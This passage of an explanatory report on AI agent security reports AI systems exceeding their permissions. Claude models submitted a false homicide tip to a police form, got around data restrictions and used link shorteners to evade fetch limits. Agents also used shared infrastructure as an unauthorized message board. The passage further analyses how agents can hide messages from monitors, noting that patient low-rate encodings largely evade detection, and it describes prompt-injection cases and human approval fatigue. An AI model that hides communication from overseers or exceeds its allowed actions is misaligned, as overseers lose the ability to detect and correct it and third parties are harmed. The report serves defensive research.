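α log₂ (α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α) / β) ≤ D(P‖Q).

When D is small, the warden can't make both mistakes rare. For example, a warden who never raises a false alarm misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^−D. When D is zero, the warden can do no better by reading the message than by guessing, however clever the warden is.

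Suppose an agent reports rising sales in one of two ways:

| | "Sales rose" | "Sales increased" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emails (P) | 75% | 25% |
| Emails with a hidden message (Q) | 50% | 50% |

Then

D = 0.75 log₂ (0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 log₂ (0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits.

A monitor that sees only one email can flag it if it contains the word "increased". This rule catches half of the emails with a hidden message and wrongly flags a quarter of the ordinary ones. These error rates (α = 0.25 and β = 0.5) make the left side of Cachin's inequality equal to 0.19, so no detector with the same false-alarm rate could do better.

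The monitor does much better with more emails. In a batch of 50, an ordinary agent writes "increased" about 12 or 13 times, and an agent that hides one bit in every email writes it about 25 times. A monitor that flags batches with 19 or more will wrongly flag an ordinary agent about 3% of the time and miss an agent that is hiding bits about 3% of the time. But by then the agent may have sent 50 hidden bits.

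An agent that hides less is harder to catch. If only one email in five carries a hidden bit, the share of emails with "increased" is 30%, and D falls to about 0.009 bits. The monitor then needs roughly 1,100 emails to be as accurate as before, and those emails could carry about 220 hidden bits. If the agent could hide a message while keeping the ordinary mix of 75% and 25%, no number of emails would be enough for the monitor to detect it.

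The calculation assumes that the monitor knows exactly how an ordinary agent writes. Cachin warns that the approach depends on how well the model fits real data. If ordinary messages were random bits, for instance, an encrypted message would be perfectly hidden, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. For language models, the ordinary distribution is hard to establish because normal reasoning text varies a lot between models and training methods (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*). A real monitor will therefore usually do worse than Cachin's limit allows.

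### What monitors can detect

In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) measured detection in a simple task. An agent running on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read an incident record and sent a short message to a second program, which used the message to choose one of 16 destinations for the incident. The record also contained a private yes-or-no fact that the task didn't require.

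When the agent hid the private fact in its messages, an outsider who knew the code recovered it in all 8,192 test rounds. Even so, 98.6% of incidents still went to the right place, compared with 98.9% for an honest agent.

A monitor's score is how often it rated a message with hidden content as more suspicious than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. General-purpose monitors scored 0.49 to 0.50. A monitor that had the agent's exact method for hiding the fact scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. When the sender was designed to keep the overall mix of messages unchanged, the same monitor scored only 0.540, while the outsider still recovered the fact 97.7% of the time.

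These monitors didn't know which private fact lay behind each message. Pandey and colleagues note that a monitor with trusted access to those facts would be stronger. A company auditing its own agent may have this access, because its harness can record what the agent read and what it wrote. The auditor could check whether the wording changes with a particular fact, but they would have to suspect the right fact and collect enough messages.

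Detection is harder when the agents belong to different organizations. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of suppliers' agents that secretly agree who will win each round of bidding. Every bid looks reasonable and the platform's operator can't inspect the suppliers' models, so steganalysis, the search for hidden messages, has to rely on patterns across many runs. Ghanem's proposed detector looks for unusual wording, timing or tool use, for results that depend on which agents took part, and for links between the agents' messages and the eventual winners. Ghanem has not yet published measurements of how well it works.

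The theory does set a ceiling. If ε is Cachin's relative entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), then

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε / 2).

For the agent that hides something in one in five emails, ε is about 0.006. A monitor that judges emails one at a time and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones will therefore flag less than 7% of that agent's emails.

Ghanem concludes that monitors can catch agents that send a lot of hidden information, but will struggle with patient agents that send little. An agent with more tools can also hide better, because it can spread a message over more channels and change each one less. A monitor can partly compensate by combining evidence from different sessions, since a small deviation becomes clearer over time.

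Anwar and colleagues suggest watching what the receiver does. People usually hide a message for a purpose, so it should help the receiver do something. Their test gives the same text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. It then compares how much the text improves each one's performance:

steganographic gap = receiver's improvement − trusted model's improvement.

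In tests with six kinds of hidden signal in summaries of loan applications, the receiver was 27 to 52 percentage points more accurate than the trusted model. This method doesn't require a model of ordinary text, but the auditor has to choose a task that depends on the hidden information. The auditor also has to test the receiver, which may underperform on purpose. The method is therefore more useful for testing a company's own models than for catching an unknown outsider.

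Schroeder de Witt doubts that monitors can catch hidden messages just by reading. In theory, if text is varied enough, capable agents can build channels that no monitor with realistic computing power can detect, even if the agents haven't shared a secret key beforehand. An overseer could try posing as one of the agents, but this fails if the agents can verify each other's identity. Altering the messages is more promising, because none of the hiding methods that Schroeder de Witt reviews has a general guarantee of working against an overseer who does this.

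### Fixed formats

A designer can act as an active warden by giving the agent fewer ways to write the same thing. In the incident task, Pandey and colleagues replaced each message with a standard form containing only the chosen destination. The second program made the same decisions as before, because it had never used anything else in the message.

The agent could still signal by deliberately choosing a wrong destination. For a private fact that is equally likely to be true or false, the researchers proved that the remaining leak is at most twice the rate of wrong choices, which was 0.028 bits per message in their test. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key.

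This result partly answers Schroeder de Witt's argument that a small leak can still do great harm. A fact with even odds contains one full bit, far more than a single message can leak. But if the leaks added up, 36 messages about the same fact could carry the whole bit, so the designer still needs to limit the number of messages.

With a fixed message, the agent can't communicate anything that doesn't fit the format. It can name a destination, but it can't mention that the incident looks unusual or that it is unsure. The menus in the rebuilt email tool, which limit each email to 10.6 bits, have the same drawback. An extra option such as "needs human attention" would restore some of the lost meaning while adding a known number of bits.

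### Cleaning up text, images and sound

When an agent has to write freely, the harness can standardize details that readers rarely need. Metere built 15 programs that hide information in an agent's outgoing content, then measured how much of it a receiver could still recover after the monitor altered the content. In the table, 100% means the receiver did no better than guessing. The last column lists drawbacks, including some that Metere reports and others that follow from the method.

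| Type of content | Hidden information removed | What legitimate content may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters, order of data fields | 100%, even with default settings | Usually nothing in English text |
| Spacing and punctuation | 0% by default, 100% with all defenses on | Deliberate layout, as in tables and code |
| Choice of synonyms | 0% by default, 100% with all defenses on | Tone and fine distinctions |
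| Blocks of encoded data | 0% by default, 100% with all defenses on | Some genuine attachments and identifiers |
| Timing of messages | 100% with a fixed sending schedule | Speed |
| Fine color detail in images | 100% for the two levels of detail tested | Color changes too small to notice |
| Average brightness of an image | Not removed, but limited to 3 bits per image | Exact brightness |
| Order of a batch of images | 100% | The order the agent chose |
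| Sounds too high or too quiet to hear | 100% | Little that a listener would notice |

With default settings, the monitor removed an average of 60.2% of the information hidden in text and timing, and with every defense on it removed 100%. The default settings change only details that Metere considers safe to change. The monitor still flagged the hidden content it let through, so a company can see which legitimate messages a stricter setting would affect before turning it on.

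Even the safe changes need care, since replacing Cyrillic letters with similar Latin ones could garble an email in Russian. The text filter also can't change the metadata around a message, so the harness should write that metadata itself, as it does in the rebuilt email tool.

Audible sound is harder to clean, because a filter strong enough to remove every possible hidden signal would also ruin speech and music. Metere's monitor therefore accepts audio unchanged only if it has a valid digital signature from an approved source, and filters everything else. This protects genuine recordings, but an attacker who takes over an approved source can send audio through unfiltered.

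The 100% figures apply only to the programs that Metere wrote, so they don't show that the monitor would stop an unfamiliar method. For example, a list of synonyms covers only the words on it. The agent can also always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

### Paraphrasing

A second model can rewrite the whole message, which changes far more than swapping in synonyms from a list does. Metere's monitor includes this option, but the tests don't cover it. Anwar and colleagues tested two levels of rewriting on the loan summaries, with two hidden signals of each type. Before rewriting, the receiver read every signal correctly, while guessing would be right about half the time.

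| Where the signal was | Receiver's accuracy after light rewriting | Receiver's accuracy after heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96% to 100% | 61% to 74% |
| Wording and grammar | 50% to 84% | 38% to 52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95% to 100% |

Paraphrasing can't reliably remove a signal carried by the meaning of a message, such as the choice of which facts to mention, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Dineen and colleagues found that paraphrasing disrupted a hidden channel that two agents had already established, but when a paraphraser rewrote every message from the start, all three pairs of agents they tested still developed one.

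Heavy rewriting also introduced errors. A model that compared the texts flagged 16% of the heavily rewritten summaries as having lost or changed important content, compared with 3% of the lightly rewritten ones. In one, "$11,457" became "more than $11,000". Another turned annual expenses into monthly ones without changing the number, which made them 12 times too high. The errors biased decisions toward accepting loans. On summaries with no hidden signal, a model's accuracy rose from 71% to 74% for loans it should accept but fell from 67% to 59% for loans it should reject, because rewriting tended to drop unfavorable details.

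The rewriting model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is much weaker than today's best models, so a current one might make fewer mistakes. It still couldn't remove signals carried by the meaning without changing what the text says. For the sales report, a sensible compromise would be for the second model to rewrite only the prose and for the harness to insert the figures directly from the original file. A reviewer should then approve the rewritten email, since Ruth will receive that version.

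### Does anyone have a reason to hide a message?

Steganography arguably matters only if the agent or an outsider has a reason to hide something and someone is there to receive it, so reviewers have good grounds not to treat every odd phrase as a threat. If an agent has no secrets and writes only to Ruth, a hidden message would have no obvious purpose. The attackers in the documented cases also had easier options. The postmark-mcp developer, for instance, only had to add a blind copy.

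But a designer can't always rule out a motive or a receiver. An attacker can supply both by planting instructions in a web page the agent reads and then watching what the agent publishes. The receiver may also be another agent. Dineen and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in 2026 in which agents working on separate tasks used shared infrastructure as an unauthorized message board. Those messages weren't necessarily hidden in ordinary text, but the incident shows agents can start communicating without anyone asking them to.

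Closing the easy channels may also make steganography more attractive, since an attacker who can no longer add a recipient has to use the channels that remain. The risk is highest when an agent knows a secret, reads text from strangers and writes free-form text that outsiders can see. Changing any one of these conditions reduces the risk, and keeping the secret from the agent works even against unknown hiding methods. If the agent needs all three, a fixed format gives the strongest protection. For an agent that only emails Ruth, removing invisible characters is easy enough to do anyway, but heavy paraphrasing would probably introduce errors more often than it prevented leaks.

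## Do reviewers notice what they are shown?

Approval screens, staging areas and audit logs depend on someone looking at them and recognizing that something is wrong. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often people do this. In most of them, people missed a large share of the problems, including some shown on their screens, although clearer screens helped.

### When every step is permitted

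In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions, copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, but sending it would break the user's rule that the auditor receive only summary totals.

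The researchers call this a cumulative violation, one that a reviewer can recognize only by relating the pending action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is evident from the action itself. An exact approval card would show the forbidden payment but not the problem with report.csv, unless the reviewer opened the file. Opening the file isn't always enough, because a table of averages, for example, doesn't show whether the agent calculated them from records it was supposed to leave alone.

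Making each effect visible is therefore not enough. Even if a log accurately records that the agent read the invoices, selected raw rows, wrote a file and asked to send it, a reviewer can still read all four entries without connecting them.

The researchers designed an approval screen that makes the connection. Trusted software records each operation and tracks where the contents of each file came from. Let L(z) be the set of sources behind file z. When the agent writes a new file z′ using files z₁ to zₖ, the software makes sure that

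L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file inherits every source of its inputs, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This can make a harmless file look suspicious, but it keeps a sensitive source from dropping out of the record.

The screen shows the user's original restriction verbatim, along with the exact tool, file and recipient. It then shows the combined consequence, which is that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries that support this statement and must decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

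### Four screens and 960 decisions

The researchers compared this screen with three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing. Six requests were harmless and six broke the user's rules, mostly through cumulative violations.

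| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

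Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the screen stated the consequence. The log screen added both the user's restriction and the history of the run, so the study can't separate their effects. Repeating the restriction is much easier than showing the history, and it would be worth testing alone.

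The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether organizing those facts helps. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the consequence screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true benefit could be large or nonexistent. The screen did seem to save about five seconds per decision.

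Approvals of harmless requests also fell, which suggests that some people became more reluctant to approve anything. But people approved only seven fewer harmless requests with the consequence screen than with the simplest screen, compared with 37 fewer harmful ones.

The consequence screen made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain of several files, and that a diagram might work better.

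The researchers did not preregister their analysis, so they could have chosen their method after seeing the data. The results may also overstate how well reviewers would do in everyday use, because half of the requests were harmful. That gave participants good reason to keep looking, while a real reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests in a row. Every consequence statement in the study was correct, and nobody has tested whether people would notice a wrong one. A wrong statement could be very persuasive if it were worded confidently and came from software they trusted.

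### Approval fatigue

People were ignoring permission requests long before AI agents existed. Older research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. People also tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. How well browser warnings worked depended heavily on their design.

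Agents ask for permission far more often than an app does when it is installed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no when asked about something they find meaningful.

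Anthropic also tested this directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They also worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual.

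Many users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse, 80 of which involved actions that ran under automatic approval. Some of these users knew the risk and accepted it because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the finished code doesn't make up for failing to review the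 actions, because a command that reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample. Only 20% of the developers reported logging or auditing what their agents did, which is a concern for anyone who relies on audits.

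Reviewers may also relax over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell during this period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work would be reasonable.

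### Reading an agent's trace

Reviewing a whole run avoids constant interruptions but requires reading a trace, the record of the agent's steps and explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In one session, a participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

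The researchers then built a new display. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve people each judged eight finished tasks, half with the old display and half with the new one.

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when people correctly spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
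| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgments out of 48, so it could easily be due to chance. People found errors faster, but when they missed one they were more confident in the wrong answer. The display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's trace listed as met, even if it had not been met, and the researchers suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence. A display for reviewers should base such marks on an independent check or leave them out.

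Confidence was just as poor a guide in a study of programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

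A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. People who found a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, while skill in Python did.

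People do even worse when an attacker controls the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's hiring advice. Of the people who saw a general warning at the start, 8.6% reported something unusual, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25% of those who were interrupted by an alert when the agent's output was suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the ranking of the three warnings is uncertain, but most people reported nothing unusual even with an alert.

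People watching an agent live can also miss what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw agents through a split screen, with the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants said they kept switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

### People and automated reviewers

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer, the main part of Claude Code's "auto mode", on the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the human testers. The reviewer is a classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs. It blocked 89.0% of the commands. According to the published counts, the testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so combining both reviews would have raised the total to 89.6%.

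This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command. It is weaker evidence about careful review, because a person who sees one unusual request a day may do much better than a tester answering the fiftieth prompt of a session. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result and chose a test with clearly dangerous commands.

The classifier is less reliable when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorize overwriting the project's history. Anthropic didn't test people on these actions, so we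 don't know whether they would have caught more. The company still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

Like a trusted approval card, the classifier doesn't rely on the agent's account of its actions. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

Giving an automated reviewer more to read can make its reviews worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that when models reviewed another model's work, adding a detailed trace lowered the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms on correct work from 39% to 60%. If they reviewed 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the trace would prevent seven misses and cause 105 extra false alarms, so it would be worth adding only if a miss were at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one item in 100 were flawed, a miss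 would have to be nearly 1,500 times as harmful. The paper also reports that organizing the trace better, by linking each piece of evidence to the option it described, cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

False alarms matter because many systems pass them on to a person. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and Claude usually tries another approach when blocked. A reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 39% would bring back much of the fatigue it was supposed to relieve.

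Even a perfect automated reviewer can't help if the person overrules it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

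| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions that people approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 46% |
| Rules the person had written in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, who approved almost half of them. Some approvals may have been real choices, since a traveler might want a lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language but didn't recommend for or against it, to avoid influencing people. Adding that the user hadn't asked for the action might have changed some decisions.

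The rules written in advance did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. It is unclear why they then approved so many of the resulting prompts. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, so comparisons with it are less reliable than the one between the first two groups.

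### Better screens and fewer requests

A better approval screen helps when the reviewer lacks a fact or would otherwise have to piece several together. Most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The agent's written replies can also improve. In tests for *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, having a second model rewrite the replies cut the share that failed the usability test from 52% to 36%.

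More detailed screens take longer to read, and they don't help a reviewer who has stopped reading. At the median times in the four-screen study, reviewing 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence statement. People also rated the two most detailed screens as much more demanding. Few developers would review that many detailed screens every day for long, so a designer who wants reviewers to use a detailed screen has to show it rarely.

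Fewer requests would mainly reduce fatigue. People in Yan's study who saw ten prompts did no better than people who saw 18, possibly because both groups spent only about two minutes on their decisions. The sharp fall in Anthropic's test came after 50 prompts. Cutting hundreds of prompts to a few might therefore make a large difference, even though cutting 18 to ten probably makes little. Comparing people who see few prompts with people who see many over several weeks would settle the question, but none of these studies did that.

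Which requests are kept matters as much as how many, as the simulations by Kodathala and colleagues also suggest. Timing matters too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when people should check an agent's progress during a long task. In their study of 48 participants, checking at those points cut the total time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, because people caught mistakes before the agent had built on them. The study measured efficiency, not safety. Still, 81% of participants preferred the earlier checks, so people don't object to every interruption.

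The manager who sends Ruth one report a month has time to spend half a minute on a detailed approval screen. A developer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day doesn't have time to review each one that way, and would do better to personally approve only the few that send data out or can't be undone, leaving the routine ones to a sandbox and an automated reviewer. Both can test whether their review works by using Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a harmful request that will never run and counting how often someone refuses it.

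## Does removing a channel prevent more harm than monitoring it?

A designer who removes a channel doesn't have to rely on attentive reviewers, but the agent can no longer do useful work through it. Monitoring keeps the useful work, but harm can happen before an alarm or without triggering one, and people spend time on false alarms.

### How the costs compare

For each email an agent sends, let p be the probability that the email is harmful, and L the loss it causes if nobody intervenes. A monitor catches a share d of the harmful emails, and catching one avoids a share r of its loss. The monitor also wrongly flags a share f of the harmless emails, and each false alarm costs c to check. If harmful emails are rare, monitoring costs roughly

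pL(1 − dr) + fc

per email. Removal costs b, the value each email loses when the agent has to use a narrower tool. Removal is the better choice when b is the smaller number.

The value of r depends on both detection delay and reversibility. If the monitor blocks an email before it leaves, r is 1. Once a stranger has read a leaked report, r is close to zero. For a mistaken calendar entry, r may stay high for days, because someone can still delete it.

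In this invented example, an agent sends 10,000 emails a year, and each harmful one costs the company $10,000. The monitor catches 90% of harmful emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, at $5 per false alarm. A narrower tool would make each email worth $2 less. The removal row generously assumes that the narrower tool prevents all the harm.

| Defense | Yearly cost if 1 email in 1,000 is harmful | Yearly cost if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
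|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Removal | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Monitor that blocks emails before they leave | $10,500 | $1,500 |
| Monitor whose alarm comes in time to avoid half the loss | $55,500 | $6,000 |
| Monitor whose alarm comes too late to avoid any loss | $100,500 | $10,500 |

At the higher rate of harm, removal is much cheaper than a monitor that acts after the email is sent, but a monitor that blocks emails is cheaper still. At the lower rate, removal is the most expensive option in the table. With these numbers, removal is cheaper than the blocking monitor only if more than about one email in 510 is harmful. It is cheaper than the monitor that avoids half the loss only if more than about one in 2,800 is harmful.

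The last row understates the value of late alarms when the same leak keeps happening. If a tool secretly copies 50 emails a day to a stranger, a company that checks for extra recipients every evening loses at most 50 emails, while one that takes 72 days to notice loses 3,600.

The base rate also affects how people treat alarms. If one email in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor produces nine real alarms and about 100 false ones a year. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it produces about one real alarm and still about 100 false ones. People who investigate that many false alarms may start to dismiss the real one, which lowers d.

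A designer can estimate p by multiplying how often an agent meets an attack by how often the attack works. The success rate differs a lot between models. *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a prompt-injection test in which attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 8.5% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If one email in 1,000 contained such an attack, about one email in 143,000 would cause harm with the first model and one in 12,000 with the second. Attackers can raise either factor by sending more attacks or better ones, so a company that is an attractive target shouldn't rely on an average.

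Some settings have far higher rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. When a model takes such actions in about one run in five, a monitor would have to be fast and very accurate to prevent as much harm as disconnecting the network.

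### A false police tip found after 72 days

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites or servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its page-fetching tool. Some cases involved US federal, state and local agency websites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal in the cases it had found.

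On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police form on a page that asked for information about an unsolved homicide. It was running a test in which it had to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the test's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal information and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions".

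The tip ended up in spam, and the police did not investigate it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The log had recorded the action, but nobody had looked at the right entry. An approval card would have shown the text of the tip, though an automated test on random pages would normally have no one to approve each step.

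Removing form submissions would have prevented the tip, but it would also have blocked many harmless web tasks, including most searches. Running the test on copies of web pages would have been less restrictive, since Claude could still have filled in the forms without anyone receiving them. But copies would not reproduce everything a live website does.

Anthropic chose the broader form of removal as a temporary substitute for monitoring that had proved too slow. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

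The link-shortening cases show how partial removal can fail. The fetch tool limited what Claude could load, but the address of a shortened link doesn't show where it leads. A tool that restricts addresses by their text therefore also needs to check where each request finally goes.

Monitoring can also reveal that a channel was never removed. In the security tests mentioned earlier, a configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth case from January.

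Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A review on that scale can be thorough, but the fourth incident was about seven months old when Anthropic found it.

Moving the monitor earlier avoids this delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier probably wouldn't have stopped the police tip, because that test deliberately gave Claude internet access.

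### Removing a channel only when the data makes it dangerous

Information-flow control is a compromise in which the agent keeps a tool such as email, but the harness blocks any use of it that the data involved makes unsafe. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with two kinds of label.

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything made from both kinds is untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data, and anything made from two sources keeps only the readers they have in common. Suppose the manager and Ruth may read the sales figures, while the manager and Tom may read the customer list. A report that uses both has the label

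{manager, Ruth} ∩ {manager, Tom} = {manager}.

The harness would therefore block the agent from emailing that report to Ruth, even if no model or person noticed anything suspicious.

Integrity labels interfere more with ordinary work. If the agent reads one email from a stranger, that email may influence every later decision. A strict harness would then have to block every consequential action for the rest of the task.

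Two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping the untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both to the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no access to tools, processes the untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security policy before every tool call. If a planted instruction changes a recipient's address, the check can block the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

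FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model continue to make decisions during the task. Suppose the user asks it to read three emails and add a meeting to the calendar if anyone has requested one. FIDES handles this in five steps:

1. The harness reads the emails and stores their text in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer can only be yes or no.
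3. The planning model looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker can influence the yes-or-no answer, but one bit is unlikely to carry an instruction. The attacker may still put false details in the meeting, because the second model read the planted text. If this matters, the designer can require the details to come from a trusted source, but then the agent can't do the task without help.

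### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The table shows the results with GPT-4o. The task figures are unweighted averages across the four settings, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
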